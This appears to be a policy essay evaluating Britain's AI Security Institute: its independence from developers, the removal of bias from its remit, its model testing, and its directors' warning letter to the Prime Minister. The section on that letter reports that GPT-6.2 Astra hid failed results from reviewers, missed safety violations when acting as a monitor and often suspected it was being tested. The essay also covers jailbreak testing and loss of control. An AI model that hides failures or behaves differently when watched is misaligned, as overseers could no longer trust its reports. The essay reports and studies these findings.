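The committee complained that the department had published too little about the measures and had set no deadline for confirming that they were complete. It recommended that for every high-profile AI post the government should describe such measures in general terms and confirm within six months of the appointment that they were in place. This would protect the person appointed as well as the public, because an investor who has sold everything cannot easily prove it unless the department confirms it.

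Most of the institute's staff are ordinary civil servants, covered by Whitehall's Business Appointment Rules. These can require them to ask permission before taking an outside job soon after they leave, for instance with a company they have dealt with officially or whose competitors' secrets they know. The department can impose a waiting period or temporarily bar them from lobbying former colleagues, though it has little power over someone who has already left. Whitehall wrote the rules for civil servants in general, but AISI's testers are unusual because they may have seen unreleased products from several rival companies, any of which might want to hire them. Publishing an annual count of the staff who asked to join a developer, with the conditions they received, would help outsiders judge whether the rules are strict enough.

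The best-documented recent dispute about a conflict of interest concerns the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate public body that funds ambitious scientific research. In the House of Commons letter of 4 September 2026 about the Hugging Face hack, Chi Onwurah also raised the case of ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, who had been the Prime Minister's representative at Bletchley and later a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Clifford had taken what she called "a global lobbying role" with Anthropic and intended to continue chairing ARIA. Onwurah's complaint was about ARIA's independence, and she did not suggest that Anthropic had received easier treatment from AISI.

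The case does show how officials approached a serious conflict of interest. The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied two weeks later that officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July. In August they agreed that Clifford could continue at ARIA if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it. His appointment at Anthropic became public on 2 September, and he decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September. Stan (2026) calculated in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the safeguards had lasted five days. Clifford stayed until 6 November to allow a handover, during which ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

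So officials thought the two jobs were compatible, and Clifford ended the arrangement once it attracted attention. Onwurah had also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by excluding someone from particular decisions. McDonald did not give an example, but said he had asked officials to consider stronger processes in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, so a review of the business department's processes would not automatically change anything for AISI's staff.

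### Who decides which dangers count

At the September 2023 hearing, Baroness Harding told Hogarth that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Its members included:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI models;
- Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI;
- Anne Keast-Butler, the head of GCHQ;
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser;
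- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, whom Hogarth offered as someone with a different point of view.

Harding also thought Hogarth was building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth asked for patience and said the question was what to tackle first. He said "people inside the frontier community" had begun to point to dangers in cyber security and biology, and that ignoring them could have serious consequences.

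Hogarth's answer is direct evidence of a shared outlook, because it means people working on frontier AI helped set the Taskforce's first priorities. The Lords committee found the same concern about the wider debate, with critics complaining that people who had developed the models were drawing attention to catastrophe and away from copyright, bias and unreliable answers. The committee thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years.

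But others were also worried about these dangers. Hogarth said that the government was receiving briefings on rising risks to national security. More recently, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited a warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, that hostile actors were interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attacks and biological weapons. MI5 does not sell AI models, and although developers may like investors to hear how powerful their products are, they have much less reason to want a government to tell customers that those products could help a terrorist.

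There was also an early attempt to bring in other views. Sam Cannicott, an official in the technology department, told the Lords committee in November 2023 that the institute would test for harms to society and would need ethicists to do it. Cannicott said that Rumman Chowdhury, a former board member of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had joined the institute's board. Fifteen months later, ministers removed bias from the remit. It is fair to say that a narrow group of technologists and security officials, including people from the companies, set the institute's priorities. The evidence that the group chose those priorities to suit the companies is much weaker.

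### Partners who can say no

The institute is meant to cooperate with developers. Camrose told the peers that the voluntary approach "brings the industry with us". In October 2026 the institute took the same approach to standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, it said that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers and would contribute to an "industry-wide effort" on best practice, which might later inform formal technical standards.

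This is close to what worried the Lords committee, since companies would help write the standards that others may later use to judge them. Excluding companies would also be a mistake, because risks now emerge during development, which the developers understand best. Publishing drafts for consultation, as the peers recommended, would at least let critics object before a company's practices became the official standard.

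Some of these partnerships are set out in memoranda of understanding, which normally record what two parties intend without binding them in law. The AI Security Institute announces on its home page that it has expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum. The government also signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, covering economic growth as well as cooperation with the institute. Through joint research, the institute's scientists can learn things they could not learn from a finished model, but they may also have to criticise a collaborator on behalf of a government that hopes the same company will invest in Britain.

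Anthropic uses similar language. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, told Liam Byrne on 4 December 2026 that it greatly valued its "partnership" with the government, including its work with AISI. White also refused to give Byrne's committee an unredacted copy of a report on the company by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, while accepting that this made METR's work hard to verify. If the institute complained about a refusal like that, it could lose access to the next model, a risk MPs don't face. That risk is realistic, since Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, reported in September that both companies might withhold new models from AISI, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

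Defenders reply that the institute publishes findings the companies would rather not see. In May 2024 it reported that all five public models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get round their safeguards, although it identified the models by colour instead of name. It has since found that leading open-weight models are about four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This finding is awkward for companies that charge for access to closed models, though they could also use it to argue for restrictions on their open rivals.

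These publications are good evidence that AISI does not simply say what developers want. They cannot rule out subtler influence, such as softer wording or a delayed release, because outsiders do not see the drafts. There is no public evidence that the institute has changed a result to please a company, so the full charge of regulatory capture is unproven.

The institute's dependence on the companies is much better established, since both its admirers and its critics describe it. The Lords committee wrote in 2024 that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve". Stricter rules on staff shareholdings and new jobs would not solve this, because a developer could still refuse to send its next model even if no tester ever worked in industry.

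## The case that its remit is too narrow

Since February 2025 the institute has concentrated on weapons, cyber-attacks, crime and loss of control, and has left discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers to others. Many critics think a public body that tests AI should study those harms too, because people already suffer them. Testing for more harms would not resolve another complaint, that AISI mainly examines models. Most people encounter AI in a product or a public service, where a model that did well in a test may still do damage.

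### Objections to the new name

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, objected most strongly to the loss of the work on bias. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the remit, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He told Fortune (2025) that the government risked neglecting a range of harms it had promised to tackle through AISI. According to LBC, he said it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan to address these harms elsewhere, and he did not insist that AISI do the work itself.

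Birtwistle also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia and the Netherlands. In the best-known Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of risk-scoring software that took nationality into account. It shows how much harm a biased system can do, but it is an awkward example to use against AISI. The software was a specialised tool, much simpler than a frontier model, so the institute would probably not have examined it under its old name either.

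The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, responded to the renaming with a statement from its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. She focused on AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and did not mention bias. Several big developers had recently announced that they would supply frontier models for national security work. Khlaaf warned that enemies could exploit weaknesses in those models or extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear the systems for use too early. She wanted the evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

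In his letter to Chi Onwurah, Kyle had described the partnership more modestly, saying the two organisations would assess what advanced AI can do in areas of science with both civilian and military uses. He mentioned finding out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but not the separate job of deciding whether the army can rely on it. Khlaaf's warning is therefore more about a role the institute might take on than the one it had.

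Some people thought the remit was too narrow because it focused on risk. In the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti, the think tank's head of digital policy for Britain and the EU, said ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. She wanted AISI to spend less effort on risk, so testing for more harms would not have satisfied her.

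### Was security always the focus?

Kyle replied to the critics that other parts of government were dealing with bias and that the institute had always focused on security. In a written statement, Kyle (2025) said the team's work did not "centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as discrimination. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Ian Hogarth agreeing that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

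The founding paper contradicts the strongest version of this claim, because it listed discrimination, privacy harms and psychological effects among the things to test. Ministers expected the harm from existing systems to increase as AI spread. They planned to study it before and after models were released, using incident reports and data on how people used them. They even named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organisations whose work these tests would build on.

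The institute did some of that work. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) listed societal impacts as an area for pre-deployment testing, led by Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience. It also published an experiment on career advice. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, then asked a language model to recommend careers while acting as the teenager's friend, as some apps do. They changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations to see whether the advice changed. In one example, a model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to a teenager with affluent parents who liked French and history. When the parents were less affluent, the figure fell to 13%, and the model recommended becoming a historian 74% of the time.

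The institute had therefore done the kind of work that Kyle later excluded. His more careful claim that bias was not central is easier to defend. Chemical and biological risks and cyber-attacks each had a dedicated workstream from the start, and by early 2024 the institute was planning to focus its societal work on psychological effects and on how AI influences what people believe. Bias was probably a fairly low priority before the renaming, but excluding it was still a real change, and Kyle should have presented it to Parliament as one.

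The founding paper also contains a better defence of the narrow remit than the one Kyle gave. Ministers wanted the institute to do research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing. Only a government can test a model against secret knowledge of weapons, whereas a university could repeat the career-advice experiment with any chatbot on the market. This defence is weaker for unreleased models, because academics usually have to wait until a model is public, while AISI often has access early enough for the developer to correct a fault. Adding a bias test to these examinations would cost little, though it would take up some of the limited time before release.

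Kyle's claim that others were dealing with bias is weaker. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, or methods of checking that systems are trustworthy. Neither, as he described it, involved testing new frontier models for bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute later found limited evidence that current assurance methods work, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). It also found that much of the system still relied on organisations assessing themselves and choosing what to disclose. Two months after that report, ministers abolished the department Kyle had assigned the problem to.

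### What falls between the regulators

The government's broader answer is that discrimination is already illegal whatever technology causes it. Narayan made this argument to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, saying that equality and data protection law applied to AI just as it did to older statistical methods (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He also said that AISI complemented the regulators by studying models before release, and that it often spoke to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

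Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before anyone used it. Narayan gave one example, the legal conditions on automated decision-making, and said that in many other areas regulators checked compliance afterwards. When she compared AI with medicines, which need approval in advance, he replied that AI was more like the internet and that Britain had AISI to assess models before release. That answer is reasonable for cyber-attacks but not for discrimination, because Kyle had told the institute a year earlier not to focus on it.

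The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its findings on 14 September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It had heard about people using AI to make sexualised fake images of women and girls, profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, single out workers for discipline without good reason, and scan faces in public without consent. Many victims do not know that AI was involved, and even those who do may be unable to find out why it produced a particular result. One faulty system can also repeat a mistake across thousands of decisions before anyone notices.

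Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, but none devoted to it. The human rights committee found that the law mostly applies when somebody puts a system to use. Responsibility therefore falls on the employer or council that bought the system, although the developer knows more about it and is better able to fix it. Large developers can also use contracts to pass legal liability to their customers. If faulty software flags a worker for discipline, the worker may have a claim against the employer, but no regulator had the power to test the software before the employer bought it.

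In its summary of the report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposed a single oversight body, independent of government and established by law. The body would:

- act as the central place for people to raise concerns about AI;
- monitor harms and risks across the economy;
- set codes of practice and transparency requirements;
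- punish companies that broke the rules.

Systems with a high risk of violating human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The committee wanted lighter rules for low-risk uses such as shopping and planning social events, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*.

Judging by these proposals, the complaint about missing subjects seems to be mainly about the government and only partly about AISI. A person who has lost a job because of an unfair algorithm needs somebody who can investigate the employer and order a remedy. The institute's scientists have neither the powers nor the experience to do that, and testing for bias would not change this. If Parliament created the new body, AISI could keep its narrow remit without leaving those people unprotected. The law that ministers promised in 2024 would not necessarily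 have filled the gap, since it was to cover only the most powerful models. At a hearing in October 2025, a witness complained that the government had described the law's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

### How the fear of catastrophe looks now

A related criticism is that ministers neglected present harms because they were preoccupied with disasters that might never happen. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which also warned of regulatory capture, made this criticism in February 2024 and thought fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated. Tech Monitor reported that the peers said the government had spent too much time discussing such threats and too little on cyber-attacks and disinformation. Their reasons were partly economic, as Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, did not want Britain to miss "a potential AI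 gold rush".

The peers thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years, a period that ends in February 2027, and so far they have been right. None of the incidents with AI agents that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited in November 2026 was a catastrophe. But the incidents showed that the peers had drawn too sharp a line between loss of control, which they treated as remote, and cyber-attacks, which they treated as urgent. The Hugging Face hack in July was both a loss of control and a cyber-attack. If AISI had dropped its work on loss of control in 2024 to concentrate on practical threats, it would have been less prepared for that hack, one of the most important cyber incidents of 2026.

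The peers' judgement about cyber-attacks has lasted better, and the subject is now central to the institute's work. Disinformation has received less attention. Ministers included large-scale disinformation campaigns in the founding paper's list of misuses to test for, but Kyle left such campaigns out of his examples of security risks in 2025.

Narayan's evidence to the human rights committee quickly became dated. In February 2026 he called the Bletchley summit "a very insular, elite conversation" about the very long term, and welcomed a shift in international discussion towards harms people experience now. The attack on Hugging Face came five months later, and in November AISI's directors wrote their warning to the Prime Minister. His remarks are also hard to reconcile with the government's decision to remove bias, an everyday harm, from the institute's remit.

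The incidents are a good reason to keep studying loss of control, but discrimination remains just as harmful. The human rights committee wanted action on both. According to Rijo, it recommended banning the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including by evading human control. In 2024 the Lords had treated attention to catastrophe as a distraction from present harms. By September 2026, a committee concerned mainly with present harms was proposing stricter limits on the most powerful AI than ministers were.

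### Testing models outside their surroundings

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) makes the complaint about method most fully. It examines how companies and governments evaluate foundation models, which are general-purpose models, including frontier models, that other companies build products on. Between January and April 2024, the researchers interviewed 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed the published research.

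They concluded that tests were useful but could not show on their own that a model was safe, because safety "cannot be tested in a vacuum". Safety also depends on who uses the model, how the product presents its answers, and which tools and data it can reach. For example, a model might answer medical questions well in a laboratory and still cause harm in a hospital where it receives incomplete records and busy staff accept its advice unchecked.

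The researchers found several other reasons to be careful with test results:

- A customer who trains a model further on their own data can override its safety features, so a result for the original may not apply to the altered version.
- A developer can train a model on the test questions, or choose the tests on which it does best.
- Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result.
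- The people whom a system affects seldom help to design the tests.
- Even a bad result may not change a company's decision to release a model.

Because of these problems, the Ada Lovelace Institute thought evaluations were most useful for exploring risks and informing policy, less ready for investigations of particular companies, and least ready to serve as a condition for putting a model on sale. It still wanted regulators to be able to block unsafe models, supported by better tests, incident reports and monitoring after release. The study drew on sixteen interviews, which are enough to identify problems but not to measure how common they are, and the field has changed a great deal since early 2024.

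AISI had accepted part of the criticism before the study appeared. In its February 2024 paper, it said that its tests were not comprehensive assessments of safety, and that it wanted its work on social harms to be based on more realistic user behaviour. Besides lists of questions, it planned studies comparing what people could do with a model's help and with an ordinary internet search. Other studies would give models tools, such as a web browser, and observe how they acted.

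Since then the institute has done more research on how models affect people. In 2025 its researchers and university colleagues published experiments that measured how far discussing political questions with chatbots changed the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. AISI has also moved further into the development process, with its October 2026 work on best practice inside the companies. There is less sign that it has moved, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended, towards the products and services where people encounter AI.

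Part of the difficulty is a lack of information about incidents involving AI systems in use. In March 2026 an MP asked how AISI systematically learned about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure, such as power or water. Narayan began his answer, published by Parallel Parliament, by describing the institute's work with developers to measure what models can do and recommend ways to reduce the risks. That work can predict some failures, but it does not reveal what has gone wrong at a particular water company. In 2023 ministers suggested the institute might help set up a way for academics and the public to report harm from AI systems in use. Companies still have no general legal duty to report such incidents.

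Developers have not made up for the missing work on social harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 evaluations by outsiders, and also drew on interviews with developers. It found that the companies' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and was declining in some areas, such as environmental impact.

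The complaint about method matters more for some harms than for others. An attacker trying to break into a network will choose the tools and remove any restrictions a product imposes, so it makes sense for AISI to test what the underlying model can do. Discrimination depends much more on how the model is used. The same model may be harmless when it drafts a job advertisement but unfair when it ranks the applicants. If ministers simply returned bias to the institute's remit, they would therefore learn little about the treatment of job applicants from a general test of each new model. It would be better for AISI to lend technical staff to the regulators that oversee employment, health and other services, and help them test systems as people use them.

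## The case that its knowledge is worth more than enforcement

Ministers defend the institute mainly by pointing to what it knows. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did so on 8 July 2026 in evidence to MPs for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). (The committee became the BIST Committee that autumn.) Narayan wanted Britain to be about the best place in the world for assessing models before release, and called the question of legislation "secondary to the outcome". He said Britain had obtained early access through "state capacity", meaning skilled people inside government, rather than regulation.

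Narayan and other defenders of the institute make four connected claims:

- Government cannot act well on AI if it knows only what companies choose to tell it.
- Very few governments can test the most advanced models for themselves, and Britain's is one of them.
- Companies share more with a research partner than with an inspector who could punish them.
- Early testing gives developers time to repair faults before anyone can exploit them.

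On this view, a new legal power would do more harm than good if it made companies share less information. AISI has produced good evidence that it knows things ministers need to know, but ministers have published much less about whether its findings change what companies do.

### What the institute has tested

AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a written answer by Narayan on Parallel Parliament. He gave the same figure in another answer there six months later, so ministers had not updated it even though the institute had kept testing. The figure includes both unreleased models and ones that were already public.

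Access has improved since May 2024, when all five models in the institute's published results were publicly available. In a Lords exchange on 16 June 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces from the official record, a minister said AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before Anthropic released them. One peer described Fable as Mythos with guardrails. In July, Narayan told MPs that the institute had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He said no other country except the United States could test these companies' closed models before release.

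Britain's advantage is its access to unreleased models as much as its skill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar bodies, many of them set up with British help. Those countries' researchers may be excellent, but they cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer sends it to them.

Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, doubted that the tests were thorough enough. He said AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was compressed. Narayan replied that AISI had evaluated the models and that its results were in the developers' published safety documents. He offered to send the committee more detail but did not address the shortened testing period. Both men could be right, because testers can examine a model before release and still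 run out of time, or never see the exact safeguards the company releases.

### The Zero Energy test

The institute's most important recent result came from a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the institute's earlier ranges, a small, weakly defended company network with a planted attack route. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The exercise would take a person about 20 hours.

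AISI then spent five months designing and building a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model had to find its own way in. Three OpenAI models tried:

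| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures in the headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. AISI was particularly struck that both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

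Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test's limits:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with the released versions.
- The network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold.
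- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That left the models with less to search, but also with fewer ways in.

The institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since a test that a model passes every time cannot measure how much more it could do. But the description would be a poor guide to attacks on real companies, many of which employ people to detect and stop intruders.

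### What ministers would have known anyway

OpenAI did not need the institute to tell it that these models were dangerous. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its preliminary tests could not rule out a "Critical" rating, the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating in the model's safety document on 17 November, two weeks before the institute published results confirming the company's judgement.

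Confirmation of a developer's claims is still useful to a government. A developer may want to play down a danger, or exaggerate it because a dangerous model is also impressive, and ministers cannot easily tell from the company's own account which it is doing.

The institute also seems to have learned something that another outside tester did not. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security evaluator Irregular, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but was not observed to attack fully hardened targets successfully. On Irregular's shorter network-attack exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%, which looks like a small improvement. In the institute's tests on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The evaluators used different targets, so their results do not contradict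 each other. But a minister who had read only Irregular's assessment might have felt safer about well-defended networks than the evidence now justifies.

The effect on OpenAI is harder to judge. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, days before the launch. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it then released the model with tighter safeguards on risky cyber requests and extra checks on people who wanted wider access. OpenAI did not credit the institute for the change, and its own rating would have been reason enough to act.

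The effect on government advice is clearer. On the day AISI published, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many small organisations will struggle to work that fast. But this kind of advice can help even if no developer changes a release, and it applies equally to attacks that use models from abroad.

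Narayan relied heavily on this point in July. When Maynard objected that Britain could not stop a dangerous release, the minister agreed, and said it could not stop capable Chinese models from spreading either. He thought the country therefore had to become harder to attack, and that this required people in government who understood the models. This is a good argument for having the institute but a weaker one against enforcement, because a country can both improve its defences and restrict a dangerous product.

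The institute is better at measuring what models can do now than at predicting what they will do next. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By May 2026 its estimate was five months. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, said he had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Ministers who want to plan several years ahead are therefore getting early warnings from people who have repeatedly been surprised by AI progress, although few others have predicted it well either.

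### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, two days before AISI published the Zero Energy results, de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter. The letter is the best example of the institute's knowledge reaching the head of government directly.

The directors warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They said the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be enough for more capable systems.

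They warned that AI might outgrow human control, though they called this highly uncertain. They gave this warning because they feared that companies might hand more of AI development to AI, which would speed it up, while people became less able to monitor those systems.

Faisal illustrates the first trend with figures from the companies. Anthropic said AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Figures like these are public, so the government does not need a testing institute to collect them.

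AISI's own evidence came from examining GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When AISI gave it transcripts to review, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and a supervisor that overlooks violations gives false reassurance. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested, which is also a problem for AISI because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

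Burnham quoted the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees and questions the Prime Minister. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gave AISI the new tasks of publishing details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in December and offering its expertise to other countries. Burnham did not announce a law on frontier models.

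The letter was probably only part of the reason for all this. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, and his office said his view came from conversations with both the institute and the heads of the companies. A Cabinet committee and a diplomatic campaign are also unlikely to have been planned overnight. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, which suggests he wanted its support for plans he had already formed.

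But the institute's support was valuable because it sells nothing. A Prime Minister who repeated Amodei's warnings could seem to be advertising Anthropic's products. AISI does have its own interest, because a government worried about AI is more likely to pay for testing. The 2026 Budget allocated another £500 million to measures including tests of frontier AI, new cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

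AISI had influenced policy before the letter, mostly through its work with the NCSC. A minister told the Lords in June that the two bodies had advised companies and regulators on preparing for Mythos, because many basic security precautions would also blunt the new models' abilities. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI and the NCSC were working out how the government should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. Ministers would also consider how companies could report near misses, and whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it should do more about loss of control. Most of this was a promise to examine options, but officials could hardly plan for a runaway agent without knowing what agents can do.

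### Faults fixed before release

In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, Narayan said that AISI's findings led to "tangible changes" in models before deployment, but he gave no examples. Cavanaugh and Camilleri took their figure of dozens of vulnerabilities from the technology department's annual report. That figure counts the problems the institute found, but does not show how serious they were or how many the companies fixed.

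There is better evidence that safeguards in general have improved. The institute's testers try to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Computer Weekly reports that the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but the need for several hours of expert work will deter many people who would have spent ten minutes.

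Some of that improvement probably came from the institute's reports to developers, but the companies also had their own reasons to improve and help from others. OpenAI links GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks to new training methods, and refers to a programme of internal and external testing and repair. It also checks the model against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds, so a single report from an outside tester can keep protecting users long after the model it concerned is out of date. OpenAI does not say how many of the repairs began with AISI.

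The Fable 5 case is more awkward for ministers. During the Lords exchange in June, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that might let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer added that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The minister did not dispute this and described the advice the government had given British companies.

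Anthropic may have repaired the worst of these weaknesses before launch, or decided that other protections made the rest tolerable. But the exchange shows that an institute with early access can find a serious problem and still have to leave the decision to the company. There is no public count of how often a developer has delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of an AISI finding, or gone ahead against the institute's advice. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much early access has improved safety.

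The Cabinet Office said in October that two pilot projects using frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities across government systems. The figure covers weaknesses in the state's own computers, not in AI models. In a similar exercise, AI Security Institute staff spent two weeks using a range of frontier models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for mistakes in how engineers had set it up. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Knowing which models are good at this work is a practical benefit of testing them, and it does not depend on any developer changing its behaviour.

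### Why companies let it in

A minister told the Lords in June that the institute had early access because developers respected it very highly. In the Zero Energy test, for example, OpenAI let government scientists use an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards, and the scientists then reported publicly how well it could break into a network. A company that expected a fine or a ban to follow might have sent lawyers to the meetings and handed over only what the law required.

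That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Narayan told MPs that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained pre-release access by law. He meant this as support for the voluntary approach, but it also means he had no example of a country that passed such a law and then learned less. Developers may cooperate because they trust AISI's scientists, because expert testing is useful to them, or because they hope cooperation will make legislation seem unnecessary. If the last reason is important, the voluntary system depends partly on the prospect of a law.

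The minister himself called Britain's access "very tenuous". Eleven weeks later, the White House was asking developers to withhold new models from AISI. Goodwill between scientists and a company does little to protect that access when another government can tell the company to end it.

### Making itself useful without early access

People outside government also value the institute's work. The BIST Committee called it "invaluable" in the same report that faulted ministers for leaving ten gaps around it, and MPs criticising policy have little reason to flatter a public body. Aspen Digital, an American policy organisation, used AISI's May 2026 findings on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as evidence that cyber defences had to change within months, although it was writing for readers in another country and could have relied on the developers' own figures.

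Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who wrote in a personal capacity, praise the institute's results but think it depends too much on early access to models, especially as it faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. They want it to develop work that would keep its value if a developer stopped providing that access.

One of Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposals is to make Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests on models, the industry standard for AI assurance, the checking of AI systems. That would make it cheaper to start a testing firm and give British firms an advantage in hiring people who know the software. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the United States. British assurance firms account for about 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, and the government has estimated that the industry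 could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support.

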